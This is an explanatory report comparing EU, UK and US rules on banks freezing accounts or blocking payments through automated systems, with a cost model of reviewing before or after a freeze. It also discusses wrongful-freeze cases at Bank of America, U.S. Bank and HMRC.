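The new Payment Services Regulation will give banks clearer powers to stop payments, but it is not yet law. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* reports that the Council adopted its position in late October 2026 and that the European Parliament's plenary vote is provisionally set for 14 December. Most of the regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force. If the EU publishes it in the first quarter of 2027, the main fraud refund rules would start to apply between November 2028 and January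 2029.

The final compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) allows a bank to block a payment instrument, such as a card, when it suspects unauthorised or fraudulent use. The bank must tell the customer about the block and the specific reasons for it, beforehand if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards, unless other law forbids this. It must assess within two business days whether the reasons still justify the block. These rules apply to all credit transfers, including instant ones, despite the older regulation that sets the ten-second deadline.

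The text therefore allows a machine to impose a block before a person reviews it. If it did so on a Friday night, the bank might not have to reassess the block until Tuesday, and the block could last longer if the reasons for it still held. The provision does not state that a person must make the reassessment. A separate rule requires free human support, at least during business hours, for customers who ask the bank to unblock a payment instrument, but the person providing that support may not be the one who decides whether to unblock it.

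The Council of the European Union's earlier working paper, *Presidency Summary Note on fraud prevention* (2025), reports that some member states wanted the rules on refusing payments and freezing incoming funds to fit the GDPR better. The Presidency, the member state chairing the talks, redrafted the rules so that only the initial decision to suspend or postpone a payment would rest on automated processing. Notification, further information and an assessment would follow before a final decision.

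This is the temporary block pending review, and on the Dutch authority's reasoning its first step would still be a decision in its own right. But the note helps banks argue that the regulation is the authorising law that Article 22 requires, because it indicates that the governments negotiating the regulation expected software to take the first step. Current payment law allows a block only if the contract provides for one, and the compromise text drops that condition. The compromise text still does not expressly permit a decision by software alone, and a working paper cannot add that permission.

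The payee's bank will get a similar power. According to Finologee, a software vendor, the bank may withhold money that it has objective reasons to think is fraudulent and return it to the payer's bank. Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* adds that banks must monitor instant transfers in real time and that failing to do so can affect who gets a refund. Both rules favour stopping a payment automatically over waiting for an analyst.

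Another part of the compromise text gives people time without relying on alerts. When someone remotely activates a banking app, the bank must notify the customer through different channels, and the app will not work for four hours. The same delay applies when someone remotely raises a spending limit. Customers can shorten the delay or opt out, but that change is itself subject to the delay, so a thief cannot use it to act immediately. If the €3,900 order came from a thief who had just activated the app on his own phone, the customer would have four hours to tell the bank before the thief could send anything.

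In the United Kingdom, an analyst can review a payment before the bank refuses it. The bank has until the end of the business day after the order to establish reasonable grounds for suspicion, so the analyst can read the file and phone the customer before the bank has to decide whether to use the four-day delay. The customer may still notice the wait, since payments normally arrive in seconds. The power to delay that payment does not entitle the bank to freeze the rest of the customer's account, or to hold a payment because it suspects the customer of being a money mule.

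## Human involvement as a legal category in the United Kingdom and the United States

Since 5 February 2026, UK law has generally allowed automated decisions if the firm gives people certain safeguards. A bank that lets software freeze accounts therefore no longer has to fit each kind of freeze into one of the three exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. Human review before a freeze determines whether the bank owes the customer those safeguards. California's new privacy rules also depend on whether a person was involved, but they apply to very few bank accounts. Colorado excludes fraud prevention from its law whether or not a person makes the decision, and US bank supervisors are mainly concerned with how much a bank relies on its model.

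### The United Kingdom's replacement for Article 22

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The new articles restrict only decisions that are both.

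For these decisions, Article 22C requires the firm to inform the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. An EU bank must already provide similar safeguards when it relies on contract or consent, so the bigger change is to which freezes a bank may automate. A UK bank needs only an ordinary lawful basis for using personal data, unless the decision uses sensitive data. The ICO's *How do we carry out ADM lawfully?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a financial firm that automates decisions to prevent fraud. The more likely basis in that example is "legitimate interests", which requires the firm to show that its purpose is legitimate, the processing is necessary for that purpose, and the interests of the people affected do not outweigh it.

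This basis suits a suspected money mule's account much better than the EU's contract exception does. The interests can be a third party's, so the bank can rely on those of the victim, even if she is another bank's customer. For money-laundering controls, a bank may be able to rely on a legal obligation, even if no statute specifically requires an automated decision.

Necessity remains a constraint. In the ICO's view, a firm's choice of how to run its business does not make automation necessary, and neither does faster decision-making on its own. A UK bank with no weekend analysts would therefore have much the same trouble as an EU bank in justifying a block that lasts from Friday night until Monday.

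If an analyst decides on the freeze before it takes effect, these articles do not apply, and the bank also has a wider choice of lawful basis. UK law now recognises certain purposes in advance, including fraud prevention, and a firm relying on one of them does not have to weigh its interests against the effect on people. Article 22B prevents firms from relying on these purposes for significant decisions that are solely automated, but a bank can rely on them if its analyst really makes the decision. The article also restricts significant, solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as payments to a clinic. For these, the firm needs explicit consent, or a contractual or legal ground combined with a substantial public interest.

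A bank that overestimates how meaningful its human review is could therefore break several rules at once. If a court finds that the analyst's approval was only token, the bank may have relied on a legal basis it could not use and given customers none of the required safeguards.

### What the UK regulator counts as involvement

Under the ICO's draft criteria, which resemble the Dutch ones, a reviewer should have the authority, training and relevant data to change the outcome before the bank applies it. The ICO adds that a reviewer should check every decision in this way. If analysts check one automatic freeze in ten, the other nine are still solely automated.

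Article 22A also requires anyone assessing the human role to consider how far the decision relies on profiling because, according to the ICO, reviewers find complex profiles difficult to explain or challenge. This counts against a bank whose analysts review scores from a mule-detection model, unless the analysts also have good evidence from other sources.

The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) recommends identifying the decision, its effect and the human role together, because a firm that is wrong about the decision or its effect can easily misjudge the human role. For example, a bank that imposes a temporary block pending review could treat the analyst's later confirmation as the decision and overlook the block itself.

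Staff-written rules are harder to classify. When a system simply applies a rule that a person has already set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards, the ICO does not count this as a separate decision. A bank might argue that the same is true of a rule that blocks any card used in two countries within an hour. But the outcome of this rule depends on where and when a particular customer used the card, which is closer to the ICO's idea of a decision, and the ICO does not require a system to be complex for the provisions to apply.

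In its draft, the ICO advises a firm to apply the safeguards to everyone subject to an automated decision, including customers who barely notice a freeze, unless the firm is confident that it can identify the people whom the decision significantly affects. This is difficult for a bank, which can rarely tell whether a customer has another account to live on.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) uses two similar terms for reviews that happen at different times. Human involvement happens during the decision and can take it outside the rules on solely automated decisions. Human intervention is a safeguard that the person can request after such a decision. The ICO expects much the same competence and authority from the reviewer in both cases. The firm must respond to a request without undue delay and within a month, which it can extend by two months if the request is complex or the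 person has made several. These deadlines suit a loan refusal better than a frozen current account. A bank that took the full month to look at a mistaken freeze would probably breach the requirement to respond without undue delay.

The 2025 Act treats the police and the intelligence services differently. A police force may withhold the safeguards where necessary, for example to protect an investigation, but only if it reconsiders the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. Article 22C gives banks no equivalent exemption, although they face a similar problem with tipping off. For the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. If an analyst had 30 seconds to object to a freeze, the decision would probably not be entirely automated under that definition, but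 the same review could easily fail the test that applies to banks.

The government can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. The regulator, the ICO, is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the code into account, but it is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The ICO published the updated draft guidance on 31 March 2026 and had intended to finish it that summer, but on 13 November it still described its guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). Firms would benefit from clarification, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

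### California's rules and the federal privacy exemption

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) has written rules for businesses that use automated decision-making technology to make significant decisions about consumers. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* explains that the definition of this technology covers tools that compute with personal information to replace or "substantially replace" human decisions. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

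A business substantially replaces human decisions when it uses the technology's output to decide without human involvement. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* notes that this excludes decisions that involve a person. For a review to count as human involvement, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. An analyst who sees only a name and a score of 0.93 would not meet these conditions. An analyst who needs a manager's consent to release an account would struggle to meet the last one.

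Human involvement has a larger effect in California than in the UK because it takes the software outside the definition of the regulated technology. That definition also covers software that applies simple rules. When a commenter worried that removing references to AI from the draft would create a loophole, the CPPA replied that the regulations apply to any technology that replaces human decisions as the definition describes.

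Significant decisions include providing or denying financial services such as loans, deposit and checking accounts, and the transmission of funds. A freeze arguably denies the customer her account and her transfers, although a bank could argue that it has only interrupted a service it still provides. If the rules apply, the business must notify people before using the technology, explain on request how it used the technology to reach a decision, and in some cases let them opt out.

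An opt-out would be useless for fraud control because money mules would use it. California lets a business avoid offering one if people can appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision, so a business that freezes accounts automatically could offer human review after the freeze instead.

It is less clear that a bank could rely on a fraud exception. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes Colorado's exempt uses, including fraud prevention, as similar to California's. The similarity seems loose for account freezes. California's definition exempts everyday tools such as firewalls and spreadsheets only if they do not replace human decisions, which offers little support for exempting a system that locks people out of their accounts.

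Most banks will not need a fraud exception, because California's privacy statute does not apply to personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. That act protects information that financial firms, including many payment companies, hold about people who use their services for personal, family or household purposes. A model that monitors an ordinary customer's current account relies almost entirely on this information. If the late-night transfer of €3,900 had come from a personal account in California, the state's rules would probably not apply to the freeze, whether or not an analyst reviewed it.

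The exemption covers the data rather than the bank, so it leaves some gaps. The federal act does not cover accounts held for business purposes, but a sole trader is still a consumer under California law. If a bank automatically froze her business account, she could therefore have rights that she would not have if it froze her personal account. Data about job applicants and employees also falls outside the exemption, so California's rules may affect a bank's recruitment software more than its fraud controls.

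### Colorado's exclusion for fraud prevention

Colorado's 2024 AI law regulated "high-risk" systems, a category similar to the EU's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed a law repealing and replacing it on 14 May 2026. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* adds that the attorney general had confirmed he would not enforce the old law over the summer. The new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a pending lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it.

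The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated technology that "materially influences" consequential decisions, including decisions about access to financial services. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect its outcome. The law firm ZwillGen points out that Colorado, unlike California, does not automatically exclude decisions that a person reviews. A firm whose reviewers check every output alongside the inputs and apply independent judgement might be able to argue that the software does not materially influence the outcome. That would be hard to argue for fraud alerts, because the score determines which accounts the analyst considers freezing.

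Colorado's law excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention" from consequential decisions, and has a separate exclusion for anti-money-laundering controls. Both apply with or without an analyst, so a bank should rarely need to argue about the analyst's role. For account freezes, the law therefore works much like the EU AI Act, in that classification depends on the purpose of the technology rather than the reviewer's role.

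The fraud exclusion also lists identity verification, monitoring and "reporting controls required under state or federal law". A customer could argue that the exclusion therefore covers only legally required controls, and not a bank's voluntary fraud model. The more natural reading is that the legal requirement applies to some of the listed examples, not to fraud prevention as a whole. The exclusion would probably not protect a bank that also used its fraud score to price a loan.

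Colorado's law defines "meaningful human review", which a person can request after an adverse decision that the law covers. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, be trained, understand the main factors behind the output, and not default to that output. A firm must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The definition is more specific than the UK's statutory wording, and its primary evidence requirement would rule out a reviewer who reads only a machine-written summary. However, a customer cannot use this review to challenge a freeze that falls within the fraud exclusion.

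### Model risk guidance for US banks

The federal agencies that supervise US banks do not have a list of high-risk uses. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering compliance. The new guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they may act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

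Under the guidance, a bank decides how closely to oversee a model partly by assessing its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions. As for purpose, the agencies generally consider models riskier if they help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks. A model that monitors for money laundering would therefore tend to have high materiality even if it never froze an account.

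The guidance does not mention human checks on individual alerts or give banks a lower rating for having them. A bank could argue that an analyst reduces the model's exposure because she makes the final decision, and the argument is stronger if she regularly rejects alerts. But she has no influence over the customers the model failed to flag, so a large share of the exposure remains.

Alert review also differs from what the agencies call "effective challenge", in which independent experts examine the model itself and have enough influence in the bank to get it changed. An analyst can repeatedly release honest customers' accounts without anyone investigating why the model keeps flagging them.

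The analyst's verdicts can still help with validation, which tests whether a model works as intended. Part of validation is comparing the model's outputs with what really happened, and for many alerts her conclusion is the best available record. But the model can look more accurate than it is if she sees its score before deciding, so the bank would also need some verdicts reached without the score.

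Human review can also serve as a temporary control. Banks normally validate a model before using it, but the agencies accept that a bank may sometimes urgently need to use one sooner. The bank should then consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. During a new wave of fraud, for example, a bank could start using a model before validating it but require an analyst to approve every freeze.

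If the bank later removes the analyst, it changes how it uses the model, even if the model stays the same. The agencies advise banks to consider further analysis when they extend a model beyond its original application. A validator might reasonably accept a model with low precision, such as the invented bank's at its looser threshold, if it only sends cases to analysts, but reject it if it freezes accounts automatically.

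The guidance excludes simple deterministic rules, generative AI, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with some independence. A bank that replaced its analysts with an AI agent would therefore have to rely on its general risk controls. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* reports that the agencies plan to request information on such systems. In the UK and California, the agent's review would not count as human involvement, however thorough it was.

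### One bank's process under each set of rules

Suppose a bank uses the same fraud model under two procedures. During the day, an analyst with the full file, enough time and full authority decides on each freeze before it takes effect. At night, the system freezes the account immediately and an analyst reviews the freeze in the morning.

| Rules | Daytime: analyst decides first | Night: system freezes first |
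|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR | Not solely automated, so Article 22C safeguards do not apply | Solely automated; allowed with a lawful basis and safeguards if the effect is significant |
| California, personal account | Probably exempt because federal privacy law covers the data | Probably exempt for the same reason |
| California, sole trader's business account | Outside the rules because a person is involved | Probably covered from 1 January 2027 |
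| Colorado | Probably excluded as fraud prevention | Probably excluded as fraud prevention |
| US model risk guidance | Model in scope; the analyst does not automatically lower its materiality | Model in scope; the bank should assess its automatic use separately |

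## How review before action changes operational risk

Where the law allows a bank to review a case either before or after freezing the account, the bank can choose partly on cost. Reviewing first gives a thief more time, while freezing first locks out more honest customers. Many of the resulting losses fall under operational risk. The Basel Framework, the international standards on bank capital published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), defines this as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. The definition includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk. Under an earlier version of the standards, reproduced in Better Regulation's *V. Operational Risk*, legal risk covers fines, penalties and private settlements.

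A refund that a bank must pay to a fraud victim is an operational loss, and so is a fine for freezing accounts unlawfully. A customer who cannot pay her rent because of a mistaken freeze also suffers a loss, but it becomes the bank's operational loss only if the bank compensates her or a regulator or court makes it pay. If she moves to another bank, the lost business probably doesn't count as an operational loss. A bank can therefore report low operational losses while its customers bear most of the losses from its mistakes.

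### What a review step adds

Review before action should reduce wrongful freezes, because an analyst can dismiss a false alert before the customer notices anything. But the account stays open while the alert waits, and a thief can use that time to take the money. If alerts arrive faster than analysts can review them, both the wait and the losses grow.

Review also adds staff costs. At the invented bank's looser threshold, reviewing 10,800 alerts a day at ten minutes each takes 1,800 hours. At €40 an hour, that is €72,000 a day, or just under €7 per alert. A bank that freezes first and then reviews every freeze needs those hours too, and it also has to answer calls from customers who cannot use their accounts. Freezing first saves a lot of money only if the bank reviews few of the freezes.

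Human review can also make decisions less consistent. Two analysts may treat accounts with the same score differently, which a fixed threshold would not do, and a customer who learns of the difference may have grounds for a complaint. Some inconsistency is desirable, because analysts are there to notice relevant differences, such as that one of two similar customers has just bought a new phone. A bank can find undesirable inconsistency by giving the same cases to several analysts and comparing their decisions.

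The last risk that review adds is misuse by insiders. An analyst who can release payments can release one for an accomplice, or tell a criminal which behaviour raises an alert. In October 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued prohibition orders against two people for embezzlement at banks where they had worked. One was a vault teller whose thefts from customers cost the bank about $292,000, according to *OCC Fines Bank of America $750M and American Express $350M* (2026). These were ordinary thefts and did not involve tampering with alerts, but an analyst has similar opportunities. Requiring a second person to approve each release would make misuse harder, but it would also delay the release of honest customers' accounts and prevent the analyst from refusing a freeze on her own authority.

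### When freezing first costs less

A simple rule compares the two main losses. For each kind of alert, let *p* be the chance that it is correct, *L* the amount a thief could take, *s* the share of *L* the thief would take before review, and *C* the harm to an honest customer whose account stays frozen until review. Suppose an analyst eventually reviews every alert and always decides correctly.

If the analyst reviews the alert before the account is frozen, honest customers lose nothing. But the alert is correct with probability *p*, and in that case the thief takes *s* × *L* before the analyst reaches it. The expected cost per alert is *p* × *s* × *L*.

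If the system freezes first, the thief takes nothing more. But the customer is honest with probability 1 − *p*, and then suffers harm *C*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Freezing first therefore costs less when

*p* × *s* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

The cost of the analyst's time does not appear because she reviews the alert either way.

The table applies the rule to the invented bank, with €2,000 at stake and €100 of harm from a freeze. An alert has a 7.4% chance of being correct at the looser threshold and a 37.5% chance at the stricter one.

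| Expected cost per alert | Review first, thief takes 90% during the wait | Review first, thief takes 20% during the wait | Freeze first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser threshold | €133 | €30 | €93 |
| Stricter threshold | €675 | €150 | €63 |

At the looser threshold, the better procedure depends on how fast the money moves. With instant transfers to a mule, the thief can take close to 90% before the review, so the bank should freeze first. If he can take only 20%, perhaps because he is using ordinary transfers that the bank can still cancel, the analyst should decide first. The two procedures cost the same when the thief takes about 63% before the review. At the stricter threshold, freezing first costs less in both cases because the alerts are much more likely to be correct.

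The result also depends heavily on *C*, the hardest of the four quantities to estimate. In the 90% case at the looser threshold, freezing first is cheaper only while the harm to an honest customer is below about €144. A freeze of a few hours may well do less harm than that, but one that lasts past rent day probably does more.

For the €3,900 instant transfer, with 90% at risk and the same €100 of harm, freezing first costs less whenever the chance of fraud exceeds about 2.8%. A bank that froze accounts at that threshold would freeze 35 honest customers' accounts for each one that a thief had compromised. This is the right decision if €100 is a fair estimate of the harm, but the threshold is unsupported if the bank chose that figure without investigating.

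### What the rule leaves out

Costs alone do not settle whether a freeze is lawful. The rule cannot create an exception to Article 22 of the GDPR, although evidence that thieves take 90% of the money within minutes would help a bank argue that an automatic block is necessary. A bank also cannot use the rule to justify letting a payment through when anti-money-laundering law requires it to stop the payment.

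The losses on the two sides of the inequality often fall on different people. The bank may have to refund a theft, whereas a wrongful freeze mainly harms the customer. A bank that counts only its own losses will set *C* close to zero, and almost every account with an alert will then qualify for a freeze under the rule.

The harm is also uneven. An average of €100 could mean that nine customers in ten lose nothing and the tenth loses €1,000. If the model repeatedly flags the same group, such as people who send money abroad, those customers will bear the losses each time, and this will not be visible in the average.

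Thieves adapt as well. If a bank freezes accounts before review only for payments above €1,000, they can send €900 several times. If they learn that analysts work through alerts slowly at weekends, they can strike on Friday night, which raises *s*. The bank has to keep estimating these quantities, which is difficult because it never learns how much a thief would have taken from an account it froze. Cases where the alert came too late give some indication but may not be typical.

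The rule also leaves out the harm to the fraud victim. When a thief is using someone's account, a freeze locks out the owner too. Including this harm raises the cost of freezing first at the looser threshold from €93 to €100. Finally, the rule depends on someone reviewing the freeze and releasing honest customers, which did not happen reliably in the cases below.

### Three wrongful-freeze cases

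The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022) describes how Bank of America handled fraud reports on the unemployment benefit cards it issued for 12 US states during the pandemic. The bank neither admitted nor denied the order's findings. At first, staff investigated when cardholders reported that someone else had used their cards. They could compare the location of the transaction with the cardholder's home, look at footage from cash machines or contact the cardholder. Reports surged in the summer of 2020, and on 28 September the bank began running them through a fraud filter with three indicators. A match with any one of them was enough for the bank to reject the report and freeze the account.

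A cardholder could therefore lose access to the rest of her benefits because she reported a theft. The bank acknowledged in an internal presentation that month that identifying fraud would require a detailed review of specific accounts, "which given the volume, is unmanageable". By June 2021 the bank had rejected about 188,000 reports, from more than 100,000 cardholders, based only on the filter's result.

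The bank does not seem to have omitted the review mainly for speed. From early October to early December 2020, accounts that the filter flagged were not frozen, although the bank had intended them to be. When the bank discovered this, it froze them on or about 17 December, except those where a request for reconsideration was pending or the bank had already reversed its decision. Some of the flags were by then about ten weeks old, so there had been time for someone to review them.

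In California, cardholders generally had to verify their identity again through the state's employment agency to regain access. That agency answered and resolved 1% of incoming calls in August 2020. The CFPB found that some people went months without their benefits and some faced eviction or lost their cars. The bank made exceptions for hardship only if the complaint reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media.

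According to the CFPB's announcement at the time, the two federal regulators fined the bank a total of $225 million, and the bank also had to compensate cardholders. The CFPB's order forbids the bank to freeze these accounts solely because an automated filter flagged them. The OCC ended its parallel order in June 2026 (Hill, 2026, *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*).

U.S. Bank ran a similar programme for at least 19 states and the District of Columbia. In the summer of 2020 it adopted new criteria for freezing accounts on suspicion of fraud, and it froze the accounts of tens of thousands of people who were entitled to their benefits. The main failure described in the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023) was that customers whose accounts were frozen had no adequate way to prove who they were. Call centre staff told them to fax an identity document, a Social Security card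 and a tax document. The bank introduced a phone app for verifying identity in September, but many agents kept recommending the fax. Half of the submissions through the app failed, according to the bank's data from 7 December 2020. The bank also froze some customers' accounts again after they had verified their identity.

Eligible customers whose accounts U.S. Bank froze between August and November 2020 needed a month or longer, on average, to regain access. The bank had to pay $5.7 million to customers and two penalties of $15 million each (Star Tribune, *U.S. Bank to pay $36M for blocking access to unemployment benefits*). The CFPB has since terminated its order, noting that the bank had paid the penalty and compensated customers (*Order Terminating the Consent Order*, 2025).

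U.S. Bank said its stronger controls had prevented more than $375 million in fraud (Bucher, 2023). That is over ten times what the case cost the bank, but it doesn't show that the freezes were worthwhile. The figure is the bank's own and covers its whole anti-fraud effort, and the comparison omits harm for which customers received no compensation. More importantly, the bank could have kept the freezes and spared customers much of the harm by processing their documents in two days instead of a month. A quicker release lowers *C* in the rule without raising the loss to fraud.

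The third case involves benefit payments rather than bank accounts, and people made the decisions. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, also pays child benefit, which people generally lose if they move abroad. In 2025 it used the interior ministry's air travel records to look for claimants who had left. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, explains that HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, before asking the claimant for evidence. It did this to 23,794 claimants between August and October.

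HMRC knew that the travel records were unreliable, since they included people who had booked a flight and then cancelled. In a pilot the year before, experienced staff therefore checked the payroll tax system for signs that the claimant was still working in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches before any suspension. These staff were not available in time for the larger exercise, so HMRC used temporary workers. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process.

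HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff manually made each decision to suspend payments, so the process nominally included review before action. But the reviewers no longer looked at the information most likely to show that a match was wrong. HMRC brought back a simpler version of the payroll check that autumn, and by mid-November it had led to the automatic reinstatement of 5,327 claimants' payments.

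By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 claimants as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible, according to a letter to Parliament from its chief executive, Marks (2026). About 39% of the matches were therefore correct, close to the precision of the invented bank's stricter threshold. Errors were especially common in Northern Ireland, where 744 of 826 claimants were eligible. Some had flown out from Northern Ireland and come home through the Republic of Ireland, so the data had no record of their return across the land border.

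The payroll check would not have prevented most of these errors. Even if it had spared all 5,327 claimants, about 9,000 eligible ones would still have lost their payments for a time. (The number of truly eligible claimants may be somewhat lower, because HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, and the National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of evidence.)

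HMRC estimates that the exercise saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million it initially assumed for the year. Its staff handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants, nearly one for each suspension. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

HMRC had little to gain from suspending payments before contacting claimants. At the 2026–27 rate, a family with one child receives about £117 a month. If 39% of the matches are correct, suspending a month earlier saves an average of £46 per case, and less if HMRC can recover some of the overpayments. By the cost rule, this is worthwhile only if a month without the money does less than about £75 of harm to an eligible family. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports that an internal HMRC document gave another reason for suspending payments, which was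 to prompt claimants to get in touch. The suspensions evidently did this, but a letter might have done so too.

An institution's own costs are also a poor measure of the harm, since in these cases they depended mostly on whether a regulator penalised it. HMRC's compensation averaged about 23 pence for each eligible claimant whose payments it suspended. Bank of America's fines, which also covered other violations, came to as much as $2,250 for each cardholder whose reports it rejected on the filter's result alone. The harm to a typical family may have differed between the two cases, but surely not by a factor of several thousand.

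### A backlog at Bank of America

Bank of America has also made the opposite mistake. In October 2026 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US financial intelligence unit, fined it $1.2 billion for failures in its anti-money-laundering controls. The OCC fined the bank $750 million based on its own findings, and FinCEN agreed to credit that amount against its penalty, according to IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* (2026). The bank admitted to FinCEN that it had wilfully broken the law, according to *Treasury Penalizes Bank of America More Than $1.21 Billion* (2026).

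Part of the problem was a shortage of investigators. The OCC had already found in a December 2024 order that the bank used the wrong thresholds for deciding which alerts to investigate and devoted too few resources to investigations. The bank filed no report for between 18% and 44% of potentially suspicious activity, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026). In some instances the bank had too few investigators for the open cases, and in others its automated systems never created a case. The bank knew for years that suspicious activity was not reaching its investigators, and the OCC found that this was still happening more than a year after the 2024 order (findings summarised in *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty*, 2026).

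A backlog of this kind can be hard to see because much of it never enters the queue. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026) reports that the bank's own tests repeatedly found suspicious activity below its alert thresholds. Yet when the bank recalibrated the system in 2021, it lowered the risk weights overall and described the aim as "case load reduction". FinCEN estimated that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs.

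When Bank of America eventually lowered its thresholds, it expected to conduct about 16,000 more investigations a month and to need 750 more staff, according to ua.news' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026). That is roughly one investigation per new employee per working day. The change revealed nearly 8,900 reports that the bank should have filed, on transactions worth about $4 billion.

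The case concerns reports to the authorities rather than freezes, and not all suspicious transactions are criminal, so the $4 billion does not measure what criminals gained from the delay. The case is still relevant to a bank that plans to require an analyst's decision before every freeze. Under that policy, each alert takes staff time, and a bank with too few analysts can make its queue manageable by raising the alert threshold. Its figures on waiting times and wrongful freezes would then improve, but neither would include the frauds it no longer flagged.

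Automating alert triage carries a similar risk. The National Law Review's *The OCC’s Recent Consent Order Is a Warning for Community Banks* (2026) describes a savings association whose system automatically closed a very high percentage of its alerts, including some it should have escalated for review.

### Partial and temporary restrictions

The cost rule compares a full freeze with no action at all, but a bank has other options. Suppose a milder restriction prevents a share *k* of the loss that would otherwise occur during the wait, and does harm *c* to an honest customer. Its expected cost is

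*p* × (1 − *k*) × *s* × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *c*

Holding only the suspicious payment is the narrowest restriction, but the thief may still be able to use the card or order another transfer. Suppose the hold therefore prevents 80% of the loss and costs an honest customer €10. At the invented bank's looser threshold, with 90% of the money at risk during the wait, the expected cost per alert is about €36 for the hold, €93 for a full freeze and €133 for leaving the account open. The hold remains cheaper than the freeze as long as it prevents at least 37% of the loss.

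At the stricter threshold, the same hold costs about €141 and the full freeze €63. Alerts at this threshold are much more likely to be correct, so the remaining 20% of the loss outweighs the hold's benefit to honest customers. A bank could therefore sensibly hold single payments on weaker alerts and freeze whole accounts on the strongest ones.

Lowering the account's limits lets the customer keep buying food while capping what a thief can take. With a limit of €200 a day, a thief who has the account for a three-day weekend can take €600 of the €2,000, so the limit prevents 70% of the loss. But the limit does not help a customer whose rent is due on Saturday. Limits may suit suspected mule accounts better, because a bank can restrict outgoing transfers and still let the customer spend wages in shops. US authorities also accept such restrictions in money-laundering cases. Legal 500 reports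 that FinCEN, in its order against Bank of America, noted that a bank need not close a risky customer's account, and that restricting products or monitoring the customer more closely can be enough.

A bank can also ask the customer to confirm the payment or prove her identity. In March 2021 Bank of America replaced its automatic freezes with blocks that stopped all transactions until cardholders verified their identity with the bank itself. Such a block is as broad as a freeze but can be much shorter if the verification works. At U.S. Bank, half of the submissions through the app failed, so many customers stayed locked out and the failed attempts created another backlog.

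Customer confirmation is also good evidence against only some frauds. It works well if a thief has the customer's password but not her phone. If he has taken over the phone as well, he can confirm the payment himself. An identity check also can't detect fraud when the account holder makes the payment. A customer tricked into sending money will truthfully confirm that she ordered the payment, and a money mule will confirm his payments too.

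Since March 2026, HMRC has given claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspends payments, and it has restored the payroll check at the start of the process. Almost half of the first 650 or so cases closed under the new process were ineligible, according to Marks, compared with 39% before. HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries by then, so the proportion may change as the rest close. A month's notice suits child benefit because the money leaves in small regular payments, but it would be useless for an instant transfer.

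For urgent alerts, a freeze that lapses unless a person renews it may be more suitable. A freeze prevents most of the loss in its first minutes or hours, when a thief would otherwise empty the account, but the harm to an honest customer grows for as long as she is locked out. If the freeze lapses by default, the bank can act at once, and the account does not stay frozen just because nobody has read the alert. The initial block may still count as an automated decision under data protection law, though a short time limit makes it easier to defend.

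The cost rule roughly indicates how long such a freeze should last. At the looser threshold, releasing an account without review risks an expected loss of €148, if a thief could still take the full €2,000. If a one-day freeze does €100 of harm, keeping the account frozen costs an expected €93 a day, so releasing it is cheaper when the review is more than about 1.6 days away. At the stricter threshold, the limit is 12 days. The fifth day without money is worse than the first, so the real harm probably does not grow evenly, and the 12-day limit in particular is likely too long.

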